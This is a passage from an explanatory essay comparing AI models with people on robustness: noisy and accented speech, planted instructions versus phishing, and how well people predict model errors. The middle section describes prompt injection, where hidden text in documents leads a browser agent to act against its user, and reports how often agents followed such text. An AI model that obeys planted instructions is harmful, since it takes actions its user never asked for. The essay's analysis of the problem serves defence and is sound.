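Evidence on second-language writing is more indirect. *The Medium is the Message* used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, among others. But real learners make mistakes that a typo generator doesn't produce, such as leaving out "the", choosing the wrong preposition or carrying over word order from their first language. Direct comparisons between models and human readers on real learners' writing are hard to find.

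Some experiments on speech have included human listeners. Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested British listeners and several speech-recognition systems on recordings with background noise or of speakers in face masks. People did better than all of the systems except the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper, which beat them in every condition but pub noise. The study directly compares people's and systems' robustness to noise, but it measures how well systems transcribe words, not whether they act on them correctly.

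Accents and dialects may be harder for machines than for people. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that five commercial speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. The study didn't measure human listeners' error rates on the same recordings, and the systems are now old.

### Planted instructions and phishing

A document or web page can contain instructions meant to trick any model that reads it into doing something its user never asked for. The closest human equivalent is phishing, in which a fraudulent message persuades an employee to open a link or give away a password.

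In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its browser agent had followed planted instructions in about 24% of test cases without special defences and 11% with them. The same year, Ho and colleagues published an eight-month experiment in which over 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees received ten simulated phishing emails. About 2% clicked on the least successful email and 31% on the most successful.

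The figures for models and employees are not comparable, so their similarity doesn't show that the two are about equally gullible. The phishing results varied about 15-fold with the choice of email, so they depend on the emails as much as on the people. The results for models must likewise depend on the planted instructions, which testers chose because they might work.

The employee rate also counts clicks by people who might still stop before typing a password, while the model rate counts unwanted actions that were carried out. Many employees never open the email, whereas a model usually reads every document it is given. The model also receives its user's instructions and the document's contents as one stream of tokens, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An employee can easily tell the boss's request from a stranger's email, unless the stranger imitates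 the boss.

Even if models and employees were deceived at the same rate, the risks could still differ. Employees vary, and one who spots a fraud can warn the rest. But thousands of copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a text that deceives one will probably deceive many others until the developer fixes the problem. A fairer experiment would give human assistants and models the same inbox, errands and deceptive messages, and count the harmful actions each took.

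### Failures that nobody expects

How much harm a failure does depends partly on whether people expected it. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people predict what a model can do. They showed survey participants a question that a person or a model had answered correctly or incorrectly, then asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected nearly 19,000 predictions across 79 tasks.

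Participants predicted other people's answers quite well but models' answers much less well. They judged models by rules of thumb that work for people, such as assuming that someone who can invert a matrix can also do simple arithmetic. Models' strengths do not follow this pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, models often did best at the skills that people found hardest.

A more accurate model can cost more to use if its errors are harder to predict. Suppose a pharmacy receives 1,000 messages, checking a reply costs $1, and an error nobody catches costs $40. One model makes 50 errors, all among 100 messages about children's doses. The staff know about this weakness, so they check those 100 replies and catch every error, at a cost of $100. A second model makes only 20 errors, but they are scattered among messages that all look easy. Checking every reply would cost $1,000, so the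 pharmacy does better to leave the replies unchecked and accept $800 in errors, eight times the cost of using the first model.

Surprisingly, the study found that GPT-4 did worse than simpler models when mistakes had serious consequences. This was partly because its good answers led people to trust it on related questions that it then got wrong, while people were less inclined to rely on a weak model.

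These results are for the models and users of 2024. The researchers suggest that people may become better at predicting models' answers simply by using the models more. But developers replace their models every few months, so what a pharmacist learns about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next.
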